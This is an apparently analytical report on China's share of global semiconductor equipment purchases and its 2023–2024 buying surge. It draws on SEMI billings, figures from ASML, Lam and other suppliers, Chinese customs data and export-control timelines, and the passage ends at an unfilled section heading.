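# China's share of global semiconductor equipment purchases and the 2023–2024 buying surge

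## How equipment purchases are counted, and what China's share has been

Semiconductor equipment is the machinery that makes, tests and packages chips. Chipmakers bought $135.1 billion of it in 2025, according to SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, and more than a third of that, $49.3 billion, went to mainland China. China has been the largest market since 2020. Its purchases jumped in 2023 and 2024, while the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were tightening export controls on the machines needed for advanced chips. In 2024 China accounted for about 42% of world sales. By the first half of 2026 its share had fallen to about 30%, although factories in China were still buying nearly as much as at the peak.

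### What a chip factory buys

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. For a typical layer, a deposition machine lays down a thin film. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it. Developer fluid washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine cuts into the film where the resist is gone. Cleaning machines remove the residue, and inspection machines check for defects and misaligned layers. A modern chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. The machines for all these steps are called wafer fab equipment (WFE), which makes up most of the semiconductor equipment market. The rest of the market is equipment for testing the chips, cutting them apart and packaging them.

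Five firms dominate the supply of chipmaking equipment. ASML, in the Netherlands, leads in lithography. It makes DUV machines, which print with deep ultraviolet light, and more advanced EUV machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light and which it has never sold to China. Applied Materials, in the United States, has the widest range of products and is strongest in deposition. Two other American firms, Lam Research and KLA, specialise in etching and deposition and in inspection and measurement, respectively. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, makes machines that coat wafers with resist and develop it, along with etching, deposition and cleaning tools. Chinese suppliers also make etching, deposition and cleaning tools, and Li (2026) reports in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that their order books are the fullest they have ever been.

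The export controls target advanced chips, which are made with newer manufacturing processes. They mostly do not restrict machines for mature chips, which are made with processes of 28 nanometres and above. Many machines can make both, so total sales to China do not show which kind of chip the buyers planned to make.

### Three sources, and what each leaves out

Most published figures for China's share are based on one monthly survey, which SEMI runs with the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ). The survey collects billings, which are the value of equipment that suppliers invoiced to customers in a period, sorted by the region the equipment goes to. More than 95 companies report to it, according to SEAJ (2026). The results cover seven regions and more than 22 market segments, and come out about six weeks after each month closes (EconoTimes, *Global Semiconductor Equipment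 Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion*, 2026). Taiwan is counted as a separate region, so China's share is billings to mainland China divided by world billings.

Equipment billings are counted by the region the machine goes to, whoever owns the factory. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big Korean memory makers, run large plants in China, and so does Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. A machine for any of those plants counts as a Chinese purchase. The billings therefore overstate what Chinese companies bought, and the regional totals don't show by how much.

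The total also includes test and packaging machines, so a share of billings is not the same as a share of WFE. In 2025, billings rose 55% for test equipment and 21% for assembly and packaging equipment, but only 12% for wafer processing equipment. SEMI attributes the growth in test equipment to AI devices and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. Most of that production is in Taiwan and Korea, so China's share of all equipment has probably fallen somewhat further than its share of WFE. This is an inference, and the size of the difference is a guess, because SEMI's press releases do not split each region's billings by type of machine.

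Chinese suppliers are the harder problem, because here the error runs the other way. SEMI and SEAJ can only add up what companies report to them, and their coverage of Chinese makers is incomplete. Some idea of the stakes comes from 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a Korean news report that cites the Chinese analysis firm Jiwei: Chinese-made machines account for about 23% of what Chinese companies spend on new equipment, and 35% of the machines in their factories. Take the extreme case, in which the survey misses every one of those machines, and apply the 23% to 2025. China's purchases would then have been about $64 billion instead of $49.3 billion, and its share 43% instead of 37%. The truth must lie somewhere between, since some Chinese makers presumably do report. (The calculation also treats all buyers in China as if they bought like Chinese companies, which pushes the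 upper figure up.)

The gap could also distort the trend. If a factory in Shanghai replaces an American etching machine with a Chinese one that the survey does not count, China's measured purchases fall while its real purchases do not change. Such substitution is under way. *半导体设备企业三季报* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the suppliers' third-quarter results, cites SEMI analysts who see Chinese chipmakers deliberately buying more of their equipment at home.

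Company accounts are the second source. Each of the five large suppliers publishes its revenue by region, and a firm's China share is its China revenue divided by its total revenue. These are the figures of listed companies, and they show which kinds of machine China was buying, since each firm has its specialities. They are awkward to add up, though:

- Revenue usually includes service and spare parts for machines that the customer bought years ago. ASML also publishes its system sales, meaning revenue from new and used machines without service and upgrades, and a China share of system sales can differ a good deal from a China share of revenue.
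- The financial years do not match. ASML's follows the calendar, Tokyo Electron's ends in March, those of Lam and KLA in June, and that of Applied Materials in late October.
- ASML reports in euros and Tokyo Electron in yen, so exchange rates move the comparison.
- Foreign-owned factories in China count as China here too.

SEAJ also publishes a monthly series that is easy to confuse with the regional billings. SEAJ describes it as the worldwide billings of equipment makers based in Japan, in yen and averaged over three months. The series does not measure how much equipment each region buys.

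Chinese customs statistics are the third source. They record the value of machines that cross the border, whether or not the supplier reports to SEMI. They also give the month and the country of origin, so they help with questions of timing. They leave out Chinese-made machines. The main customs heading for chipmaking machines also includes machines that make flat panel displays, a large industry in China, so analysts have to remove those first. Much test and inspection equipment is classified under other headings.

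The sources also record the same machine at different times. Customs officers record it when it arrives, while the supplier records it when it sends the invoice and may not book the revenue until later. Among Chinese suppliers, according to 张, Piotech usually takes 3 to 6 months from order to delivery, and customers then spend roughly 3 to 24 months installing and testing a machine before the supplier books the revenue. A burst of orders can therefore take a year or two to appear in suppliers' accounts.

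None of the three shows whether a machine is running, and an invoice doesn't show why it was bought. A jump in purchases may mean new factories. It may also mean stockpiling (buying more machines or parts than can be installed soon and storing the rest) or a pull-forward (buying earlier than planned, so that later purchases fall by a similar amount).

### The annual figures

| Year | China ($bn) | World ($bn) | China's share | World without China ($bn) |
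|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 28.4 | 107.6 | 26% | 79.2 |
| 2023 | 36.6 | 106.3 | 34% | 69.7 |
| 2024 | 49.55 | 117.14 | 42% | 67.6 |
| 2025 | 49.31 | 135.06 | 37% | 85.8 |

The first two rows come from SEMI (2024) and the last two from SEAJ. The Chinese figure for 2022 is back-calculated from the 29% growth SEMI reported for 2023.

SEAJ describes 2025 as the sixth consecutive year in which China was the largest market, so its annual run began in 2020. In its June release, SEAJ (2026) called the first quarter of 2026 China's twelfth consecutive quarter in first place, so the quarterly run began in the second quarter of 2023. In the earlier years, China was the largest buyer over each full year but not in every quarter.

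China's billings rose 29% in 2023 and 35% in 2024, then slipped 0.5% in 2025. SEMI (2025) attributes the 2024 rise to an aggressive expansion of capacity and government backing for domestic chip production. Billings in 2025 were still about 35% above their 2023 level and nearly three-quarters above their 2022 level, so China's share fell that year without its purchases returning to earlier levels.

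### Separating the numerator from the denominator

China's share of global equipment billings rose between 2022 and 2024 because its purchases grew while purchases elsewhere fell. China's billings increased by about $21 billion, and billings everywhere else decreased by almost $12 billion, from $79.2 billion to $67.6 billion.

If the rest of the world had kept spending $79.2 billion a year, world billings in 2024 would have been $128.75 billion, and China's $49.55 billion would have been about 38% of the total. China's actual share was 42%, so of the 16 points it gained after 2022, about 12 came from its own buying and about 4 from lower spending elsewhere.

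The split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. If China's purchases are instead held at $28.4 billion while the rest of the world's shrink, China's share rises from 26% to 30%, so the slump accounts for a bit over 3 points before rounding. Either way, China's own purchases explain at least three-quarters of the rise, so the surge was real, though the headline percentage exaggerated it somewhat.

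Taiwan accounted for close to nine-tenths of the decline in equipment billings outside China from 2022 to 2024. SEMI reported that Taiwan's billings fell 27% in 2023, to $19.6 billion, and another 16% in 2024, to $16.6 billion, a total drop of about $10 billion. Korea also bought less in 2023, when memory makers were working off unsold stock, and its purchases recovered slightly in 2024. Europe's purchases fell by a quarter in 2024, while North America's rose in both years.

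In 2025 the same arithmetic ran backwards:

| Region | 2024 ($bn) | 2025 ($bn) | Change ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 49.55 | 49.31 | −0.24 |
| Taiwan | 16.56 | 31.50 | +14.94 |
| South Korea | 20.47 | 25.75 | +5.28 |
| North America | 13.69 | 10.89 | −2.80 |
| Japan | 7.83 | 9.52 | +1.69 |
| Europe | 4.85 | 2.86 | −1.99 |
| Rest of world | 4.19 | 5.23 | +1.04 |

Taiwan and Korea together increased their spending by $20.2 billion, more than the growth of the entire world market, because North America and Europe cut back. SEMI attributes Taiwan's 90% jump to new capacity for AI and high-performance computing, and Korea's 26% to investment in HBM and in DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. If those two regions had spent the same as in 2024, China's share in 2025 would have been 43%, slightly higher than the year before. Taiwan's increase alone accounts for about four and a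 half of the nearly six percentage points by which China's share fell.

Much of the rise and fall in China's share therefore comes from Taiwan's investment cycle, mainly TSMC's spending plans. China's spending in dollars is a better first measure of whether it is buying more or less equipment.

### The quarterly path to 2026

China's share fell less evenly by quarter than by year. It was about 47% at the start of 2024. Asia Economy's *SEMI "Q2 Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Up 4% YoY... China Share 46%"* reports a share of 46% for the second quarter, when China's billings grew 62% from a year earlier and Korea's fell 20%. The table continues the series from 2025. Its figures for the second and third quarters of 2025 come from TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Surge 24% in Q2 2025 to $33.07 bn* and Evertiq (2025), and those for the second quarter of 2026 come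 from 박 (2026), *한국 반도체 장비 매출 1년 새 54% 급증*, a Korean report of SEMI's release. The rest come from SEAJ.

| Quarter | China ($bn) | World ($bn) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 10.26 | 32.05 | 32% |
| Q2 2025 | 11.36 | 33.07 | 34% |
| Q3 2025 | 14.56 | 33.66 | 43% |
| Q4 2025 | 13.13 | 36.27 | 36% |
| Q1 2026 | 10.99 | 36.55 | 30% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.91 | 40.53 | 29% |

China's share can change sharply within a few quarters, so a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. In the third quarter of 2025, China's billings rose 28% from the previous quarter while spending elsewhere dipped, which brought its share back to 43%, about its level during the surge. Two quarters later the share was 30%. Evertiq's table lists China's billings for the third quarter of 2024 as $12.29 billion, which does not fit the 13% annual growth in the same row. A figure of about $12.9 billion would fit,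 and would put China's share in that quarter at roughly 42 to 43% as well.

China bought more semiconductor equipment in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but its purchases grew more slowly than the world total. In the second quarter, its billings rose 5% from a year before, while Taiwan's rose 24% and Korea's 54%. Spending outside China as a whole rose by almost a third. China's quarterly billings were $11.91 billion, compared with $10.89 billion for Taiwan and $9.08 billion for Korea. Its lead over Taiwan therefore shrank to about $1 billion, from more than $2.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025. SEMI still expects China to remain the largest market through 2028.

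World billings then rose to $48.84 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier and the third record in a row. EconoTimes does not break down that total by region, but if China had matched the $14.56 billion of its best quarter in 2025, its share would have been about 30%. To return to its 2024 share of 42%, it would have had to buy more than $20 billion of equipment in three months.

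## What the five largest suppliers sold to China

In their 2024 financial years, ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China, 39% of their combined revenue. These totals come from the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a study that a committee of the US Congress published in October 2025. (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party.)

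The committee spent 11 months on the study. At its request, all five firms supplied sales data for the financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It then sent each firm a summary of the findings about that firm and took account of the replies. The committee assumed that the data were accurate, and it keeps the underlying documents on file. It wanted a far wider ban on sales to China, and its language reflects that. The revenue totals are harder to slant, because the firms publish revenue by region anyway.

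The $38 billion total combines the five suppliers' financial years, which end in different months, so it does not match any calendar year. It probably includes sales from both the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024. The committee also converted euros at $1.14 for every year, although the euro averaged about $1.08 in 2024. At the lower rate, the total would be about $0.6 billion smaller.

China's purchases from the five suppliers were 66% higher in 2024 than in 2022, and its share of their revenue was 56% higher. In 2022, its purchases must therefore have been about $23 billion and its share about 25%. The suppliers' revenue from everywhere else fell from roughly $69 billion in 2022 to just under $60 billion in 2024.

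### China's share at each firm

ASML's shares for 2023 and 2024 come from its results presentation for the end of 2024 (ASML, 2025), and those for 2025 come from TrendForce, a market research firm. Lam's quarterly figures come from EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026). The House committee's shares for Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials come from Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Lam's annual shares and the last two rows are calculations from the committee's data. Financial years are named for the year in which they end.

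| Firm | Year ends | Denominator | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, years | December | System sales | 29% (2023), 41% (2024), 33% (2025) |
| ASML, quarters | December | System sales | 47% (Q3 2024), 27% (Q4 2024), 36% (Q4 2025) |
| ASML, years | December | Total net sales | 36% (2024), about 20% (2026, forecast) |
| Lam, years | June | Revenue | 26% (2023), 42% (2024) |
| Lam, quarters to | June | Revenue | 43% (Sept 2025), 26% (June 2026), 35% (Sept 2026) |
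| Tokyo Electron | March | Revenue | 44% (2024) |
| Applied Materials | October | Revenue | 36% (2024) |
| Applied and KLA together | October, June | Revenue | about 38% (2024) |
| All five | Mixed | Revenue | 25% (2022), 39% (2024) |

In 2023, one group of Chinese customers brought in 10% of Lam's worldwide revenue and 39% of its China revenue, so China as a whole brought in about 26% of worldwide revenue (10 ÷ 39). The same calculation gives 42% for 2024.

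By similar arithmetic, ASML accounts for about $11.6 billion of the $38 billion, Lam for $6.3 billion and Tokyo Electron for $5.8 billion. That leaves about $14.4 billion for Applied Materials and KLA, or 38% of their joint revenue. China accounted for 36% of Applied's revenue, and Applied is much larger than KLA, so KLA's share was probably above 40%, though rounding in the inputs could shift that estimate by several percentage points.

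China's share of ASML's system sales probably peaked in the first half of 2024, at 48%, or about €4.2 billion. These figures come from subtracting third- and fourth-quarter sales from the annual totals. The share was only slightly lower in the third quarter, then fell 20 percentage points in the fourth.

### Why ASML has two shares for 2024

China took 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024 but 36% of its total net sales, which include service and upgrades. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2024 annual report, has the two world totals needed to reconcile them:

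| 2024 | World (€bn) | China's share | China (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System sales | 21.8 | 41% | 8.9 |
| Service and upgrades | 6.5 | about 19% | 1.3 |
| Total net sales | 28.3 | 36% | 10.2 |

The China figures in the service row are the difference between the other two rows. Because of rounding, China's share of service could be anywhere from 15% to 23%, but even 23% was far below its share of new machines. One likely reason is that ASML earns a growing part of its service revenue from maintaining and upgrading EUV machines, which Chinese factories don't have.

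Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog Fueled Surge* (2026) puts China's share of ASML's revenue at 29% in 2023, 36% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The 2023 and 2025 figures are shares of system sales, but the 2024 figure is a share of total net sales. The series therefore understates the changes, showing a rise of 7 points and then a fall of 3. Measured by system sales in all three years, China's share rose 12 points to 41% in 2024, then fell 8 points in 2025.

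By the committee's count, China received 59% of the lithography machines that ASML sold in 2024, up from 44% in 2023 and 29% in 2022. That is about 247 machines in 2024, 198 in 2023 and 100 in 2022. China's share of units is much higher than its share of revenue because the machines it can buy are cheaper than EUV machines.

### How sales can jump without new orders

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in January 2025 that the company's revenue in China had been so high because it was still working through a backlog of orders from 2022, when it could not build enough machines for the whole market (MarketBeat, *ASML Q4 2024 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*).

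During that shortage, ASML booked €56.9 billion of orders in 2021 and 2022 but sold only €29.1 billion of machines, which added almost €28 billion to its backlog. Many Chinese orders waited while ASML served other customers. In 2023, chipmakers elsewhere cut investment and postponed deliveries, and ASML used the freed production slots to fill the Chinese orders. Some of the five suppliers likewise told the committee that they had shipped Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022 to make up for revenue lost elsewhere. China's share could therefore have jumped in 2023 and 2024 even if Chinese customers had ordered nothing new.

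ASML's order totals fit this account. In 2023 and 2024, its machine sales exceeded new orders by €4.8 billion, so its backlog shrank. But these totals cover all countries and don't show how much of the reduction came from filling Chinese orders.

Postponements elsewhere also raised China's share by lowering ASML's sales to other customers. ASML reported that several customers had pushed back new factories, which delayed EUV deliveries in particular. These delays freed little capacity for China, which can buy only DUV machines. System sales to Taiwan fell by about €4.2 billion in 2024, while those to China rose by about €2.6 billion. If sales outside China had held steady, China's share would have risen to about 36% instead of 41%. Larger deliveries to China therefore explain somewhat more than half of the increase in its share that year.

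Old orders do not fully explain China's share of ASML's system sales, which exceeded the company's forecasts in 2025. Fouquet had expected the share to drop back that year once ASML had delivered those orders. ASML initially forecast a bit over 25%, and in July 2025 it still forecast about 25%. China's share was 33% for the year, or about €8.1 billion of machines, compared with €6.1 billion at 25%. In the last quarter, it was 36%. In ASML's *Financial performance* for 2025, its finance chief, Roger Dassen, described the DUV business in China as "stronger than anticipated".

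ASML knew its backlog when it made the forecast, so a €2 billion underestimate suggests that Chinese customers placed new orders, or at least wanted their machines sooner. The backlog probably explains much of ASML's sales to China in 2023 and 2024, but it is a poor explanation for its 2025 sales there.

ASML has spoken only in general terms about how much business it might lose to export controls. In its annual report for 2025, ASML (2025) warned that changes in the controls could materially affect the volume, mix and timing of its sales. In November 2025 the European Union extended a Dutch licence requirement for immersion machines to all its member states. These DUV machines print through a layer of water to make finer patterns. ASML reported no change for itself, since it already needed a Dutch licence. In 2022 Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, expected at most a "temporary hiccup"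 even if China were shut out entirely, because chipmakers would build the factories somewhere else.

Up to 2024, the controls changed what ASML sold to China more than how much it sold. The Dutch government restricted ASML's three most advanced immersion models in late 2023. Chinese orders for two of them then dropped to zero, according to the committee, while orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

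### Why the shares differ between firms

ASML's older product lines depended on China more than the company as a whole did. EUV machines made up 38% of its system sales in 2024, and none went to China, which accounted for about two-thirds of its other system sales. China still accounted for more than 60% of non-EUV system sales in 2025, so its share of ASML's total fell that year largely because EUV sales to other countries grew.

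Lam differed in that more than half of the increase in China's share of its revenue came from falling sales elsewhere. Lam sells much of its equipment to memory makers, because flash memory has many stacked layers, which require repeated deposition and etching. Memory makers outside China cut their investment sharply in 2023. Between Lam's 2023 and 2024 financial years, its revenue outside China fell by roughly a third, while its China revenue rose from about $4.4 billion to $6.3 billion. If revenue outside China had held steady, China's share would have reached about 33% instead of 42%.

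KLA's high share may partly reflect local competition, since its inspection machines probably had fewer Chinese rivals than etching, deposition or cleaning tools did. Applied Materials sells almost every kind of machine except lithography tools, and its 36% share was close to the group's average.

National export rules also affect what each supplier can sell. American firms need a US licence to sell controlled equipment to most of the Chinese chipmakers that the US government has targeted. Tokyo Electron and ASML are mostly subject to Japanese and Dutch rules, which cover fewer machines and fewer customers. In 2024, the three American firms together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies already on a US restriction list. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion.

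Without those sales, Tokyo Electron's China share would drop from 44% to about 38%, roughly level with the American firms. The difference in rules could therefore explain the whole gap. The comparison is rough because Tokyo Electron's financial year ended months before theirs.

### What kinds of customer bought the equipment

State-owned companies provided 69% of the five firms' China revenue in 2024. The committee counted a company as state-owned if the Chinese government ultimately held at least 50.1% of it. Foreign-owned plants and private Chinese companies together provided at most the other 31%. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of worldwide revenue that came from Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled at each of the five firms.

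The committee also measured sales to "restricted entities", its term for companies on at least one of three US government lists and their known affiliates. Only one of the lists, the Commerce Department's Entity List, restricts exports directly. The other two cover investment and links to the Chinese military. A sale to a restricted entity was therefore not necessarily illegal, and the committee did not accuse any of the suppliers of breaking the law.

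The share of sales that went to restricted companies depends heavily on the date of the list. Companies that were restricted by February 2025 provided 45% of the China revenue of four of the suppliers over 2022 to 2024. The committee left out Applied Materials because its data followed a different definition. But many of these customers were added to the lists only in December 2024, after most of the sales. In 2024, the three American firms earned 1.5% of their worldwide revenue from companies that were already restricted at the time, down from 3.4% in 2022. ASML and Tokyo Electron together earned 9% of theirs from such companies. The committee reports a 56% fall in the American firms' sales to these customers in its main text, but 16% growth in a note. The drop from 3.4% to 1.5% of revenue supports the main text.

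Lam's customer mix changed the most. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already under restriction fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that the US government would later restrict rose by roughly $3 billion. The committee suspects that the second group was buying on behalf of the first. The timing is consistent with this, but total sales alone cannot establish it. Five restricted companies were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five suppliers. They include SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and YMTC, its largest maker of flash memory.

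### The record to late 2026

China's share of Lam's revenue has varied widely since the surge. It was 43% in the quarter to September 2025, 26% in the quarter to June 2026 and 35% in the following quarter, when China accounted for $2.89 billion of Lam's record revenue. In its filing for that quarter, Lam said US licence requirements had reduced its China revenue and might reduce it further. It also warned that the rules exposed it to more foreign competition.

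In January, Dassen said ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its total net sales in 2026. ASML was then forecasting sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, which put China at roughly €7.3 billion. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) reports that ASML had raised the forecast to €44 billion to €45 billion by October. At that level, €7.3 billion would be 16% of sales, and a 20% share would be €8.9 billion.

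ASML is also short of capacity again, as it was in 2022, and its managers expect demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028. This time, there was no sign at the start of the year of an unusually large backlog of Chinese orders. Dassen's 20% figure was about the same as China's share of the total backlog.

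## Why purchases rose when they did

Chinese chipmakers could anticipate most of the export controls, and many news reports attribute the surge to a rush to buy before each deadline. That explanation fits the second half of 2023 well, especially for lithography machines. It fits 2024 less well, because purchases stayed high after the deadlines had passed, and it does not easily explain 2025, when forecasters expected a slump that did not come.

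### What buyers could foresee

The US gave almost no warning of its first set of rules. On 7 October 2022 it restricted exports of equipment for making advanced chips, and the rules took full effect within two weeks. According to *Tech War or Phony War* (Fuller, 2023), an assessment of the controls' first year, the rules targeted logic chips (such as processors) at 16/14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory with 128 or more layers.

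Later rules came with more notice. Fuller gives the dates for Japan and the US, and Apricitas' *The US-China Chip War is Escalating*, an economics newsletter article, gives the dates for the Netherlands.

| Date | Control | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | US restricts equipment for advanced chips | Days |
| 23 July 2023 | Japanese rules take effect | Some months, after an announcement in spring |
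| September 2023 | Dutch rules take effect, but deliveries that already have approval may continue until January 2024 | About six months, from publication in June to the last deliveries |
| 17 October 2023 | US widens its rules, with effect from mid-November | One month |
| December 2024 | US adds many Chinese companies to its Entity List and restricts more types of machine | Little formal notice, but months of expectation |

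Buyers also had informal warning of new controls. News of an agreement between the US, Japan and the Netherlands circulated in early 2023, before Japan or the Netherlands had published a rule. Mobile World Live (2024) reported that the US was asking its allies for further controls in March 2024, nine months before it issued its own rules in December.

When a ban is announced before it takes effect, buyers have reason to purchase early because waiting costs more than storage. Suppose, for illustration, that owning an idle machine costs 10% of its price a year, and that a factory would lose the equivalent of the full price if it could never get the machine. Buying two years early is then worthwhile if the chance of a ban is above 20%. If the missing machine would idle a whole production line, and the loss is ten times its price, a 2% chance is enough. A published deadline makes the ban nearly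 certain for the machines on the list, so purchases of those machines should peak just before the deadline. But a vague fear of future rules can also justify buying early, even for machines that no government has yet proposed to restrict.

Long lead times for chipmaking machines limit how quickly buyers can respond to a deadline, though. Apricitas points out that most of the machines China imported in 2023 were ordered the year before. A factory that first ordered a machine in June 2023 was unlikely to receive it by December, but one that already had an order, as many of ASML's Chinese customers did, could ask for earlier delivery. A peak before a deadline may therefore consist largely of old orders, so it is weak evidence of when buyers decided to expand.

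Buyers could not fully rely on the deadlines. Bloomberg's *China buys near-record US$40 bil of chip gear to beat US curbs* (2024) reports that ASML cancelled some shipments of its top machines weeks before the Dutch cut-off, at the US government's request. The cancellations gave buyers reason to schedule future deliveries further ahead of any deadline.

### What Chinese customs recorded

China imported almost $40 billion of chipmaking machines in 2023, by Bloomberg's calculation from customs data. That was 14% more than in 2022 and the second-highest total since the data began in 2015. But the growth was very uneven within the year. Mobile World Live gives Bloomberg's totals for January to July of three successive years, and subtracting them from the annual totals gives the remaining months:

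| Period | Imports ($bn) | A year earlier ($bn) | Change | Monthly average ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–July 2023 | 18.0 | 21.6 | −17% | 2.6 |
| August–December 2023 | about 22 | about 13.5 | over +60% | 4.4 |
| January–July 2024 | 25.9 | 18.0 | +44% | 3.7 |

The subtraction assumes Bloomberg counted the same types of machine each time. If it did, all of 2023's growth came after July, when the Japanese rules had just taken effect and the Dutch deadline was approaching. Imports then dropped about 16% from their late-2023 pace, which looks like a modest aftereffect of rushed buying, but were still far above their early-2023 level.

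Some of the growth rates reflect a weak base. *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders* (Cao, 2023) reported imports of $4.3 billion in October 2023, nearly 80% more than the $2.4 billion of a year earlier. (The total includes machines for making flat-panel displays.) The first US controls came in October 2022, when imports were already low. The increase was closer to 40% when measured against the monthly average for January to July 2022, about $3.1 billion. Growth for January to July 2024 likewise falls from 44% to 20% when measured against 2022.

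Lithography shows the clearest peak. In December 2023, the last month before the Dutch cut-off, China imported $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, almost 1,000% more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg. That implies only about $100 million in December 2022, or roughly three machines at the average 2023 price, so the monthly average for 2023 is a better comparison. Apricitas counts 176 Dutch machines in 2023, worth about $6 billion, or $0.5 billion a month. December's imports were a little over twice that average.

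China's lithography imports from all countries rose by more than 270% in 2023, to over $7 billion. The increase of about $5 billion roughly equaled the growth in all Chinese imports of chipmaking machines. Imports of etching and deposition machines also reached records, so purchases of some other kinds must have fallen, if the lithography and overall figures cover the same customs categories. A rush to buy before the Dutch deadline would produce this concentration, because the deadline applied to lithography and Chinese buyers had the fewest alternatives there. Fuller found that Chinese suppliers had no commercial presence in lithography, although they had won a quarter of Chinese foundries' deposition purchases by 2022.

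### Reports of full warehouses

In early 2023, Pan reported in *Chinese chip firms stockpile equipment ahead of US-Japan-Netherlands agreement* that a large Beijing equipment company had "filled several large warehouses" with materials and components, including some that were not under US control. A second person, who sourced Japanese products for Chinese customers from Tokyo, described companies "overbuying" parts and machines beyond their production plans. Traders in used machines also reported a jump in enquiries.

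This is weak evidence about a $50 billion market. Pan relied on two unnamed people and acknowledged having little hard data. The company with the warehouses made equipment, so the parts it was storing for future machines would mostly not count as equipment purchases. The customs data then available showed imports falling. China imported 4,789 units of chipmaking equipment in December 2022, 35.3% fewer than a year earlier, and imports stayed below the previous year's level through July 2023. Some companies may well have been hoarding in early 2023, but their purchases were too small, or their deliveries too slow, to raise the national total.

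Later reports of stockpiling are mostly inferences from the import figures. Cao attributed October's increase to stockpiling, and Mobile World Live did the same for the first seven months of 2024. But Mobile World Live also reported that SMIC had raised its capital spending by 30%, which suggests that at least some of the machines were for new production lines. The number of reports adds little support because some share a source. *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports* (Tsui, 2024), for example, drew on the same Bloomberg report of 14% growth.

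### Rush, expansion or permissive rules

Deadlines alone do not explain the surge. Purchases of the machines about to come under control did peak, and orders for two of the newly restricted ASML models then fell, but total purchases did not fall because customers moved on to machines they could still buy. China's billings were still growing fast in the second quarter of 2024, after the Dutch cut-off. Tokyo Electron's sales to China rose 80% in the same quarter, to ¥277 billion, or half of its revenue, nearly a year after Japan's rules took effect.

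The Dutch deadline can explain only part of the increase in purchases. Even if the entire $5 billion rise in lithography imports in 2023 came from buyers rushing to beat it, China's total billings grew by another $13 billion in 2024. The rush mainly changed when particular machines arrived.

A second explanation is that China was expanding its chip industry with state support and would have bought the machines anyway. If so, purchases should have grown across many kinds of equipment, had little connection to the deadlines, and lasted as long as the building programme. SEMI's descriptions fit this explanation. SEMI (2023) attributed China's strong purchases in the third quarter of 2023 to demand for mature-node technologies, most of which the controls did not cover, and SEMI attributed the high purchases of 2025 to continued investment in mature chips and some advanced capacity. In February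 2025, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported that SMIC had warned of possible oversupply in mature chips. Machines in storage don't add to the supply of chips, so many of the purchases must have gone into production.

US export controls probably caused some of China's expansion in chipmaking capacity by making dependence on foreign chips look dangerous. Chinese firms had been adding capacity for years, but The Edge Malaysia's *China seen leading in chipmaking investment again in 2025, Semi group says* (2025) describes a rapid expansion from mid-2023 that was partly a response to US restrictions. Fuller also mentions a $143 billion state package for the chip industry that followed the October 2022 rules, although the government soon said it was scaling the package back. Expansion of this kind was a response to the controls but not a rush to buy before a deadline, and purchase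 data cannot separate it from the expansion China would have undertaken without them.

Fuller argues that US licensing was "surprisingly loose". After October 2022, the big American suppliers' sales to China fell for most of three quarters, then jumped in the third quarter of 2023. Fuller describes companies learning what the Commerce Department would approve. A source close to American equipment makers said the department was widely approving licences with little regard for its own technical limits. SMIC also ordered machines for its older factories that, according to Fuller, made sense only for its advanced factory in Shanghai. YMTC, by contrast, faced much stricter licensing.

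The rules had gaps. The original US rule on lithography covered machines that could print features of 45 nanometres or less. It calculated feature size by multiplying a process factor, set at 0.35, by the wavelength of the light and dividing by the lens aperture. By this formula immersion machines came out at 50 nanometres and were not covered, although they can print features of 38 nanometres. In October 2023, the US tightened the lithography rule but loosened others by applying some restrictions to equipment "designed for" advanced chips instead of equipment "capable of" making them. Fuller took Japan's strong exports after July as a sign that such wording let a lot of equipment through.

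The recovery in American sales supports Fuller's account, since the Dutch and Japanese deadlines did not apply to American machines, although buyers could have been anticipating the US update of October 2023. Apricitas reports that in the year to the end of 2023, China's share of revenue rose from 17% to 45% at Applied Materials, from 24% to 40% at Lam and from 23% to 41% at KLA. The claim about lenient approvals is harder to verify, because it rests mainly on one anonymous interview and the fact that SMIC made an advanced chip for Huawei.

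By value, the narrow scope of the rules probably mattered more than generous licences. In 2024, the American suppliers earned very little from companies already under US restrictions. Most of what China bought was for customers or factories the rules didn't cover. This explains how purchases could rise despite the controls, but either the rush or the expansion is still needed to explain why buyers wanted the machines.

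### The slump that SEMI kept forecasting

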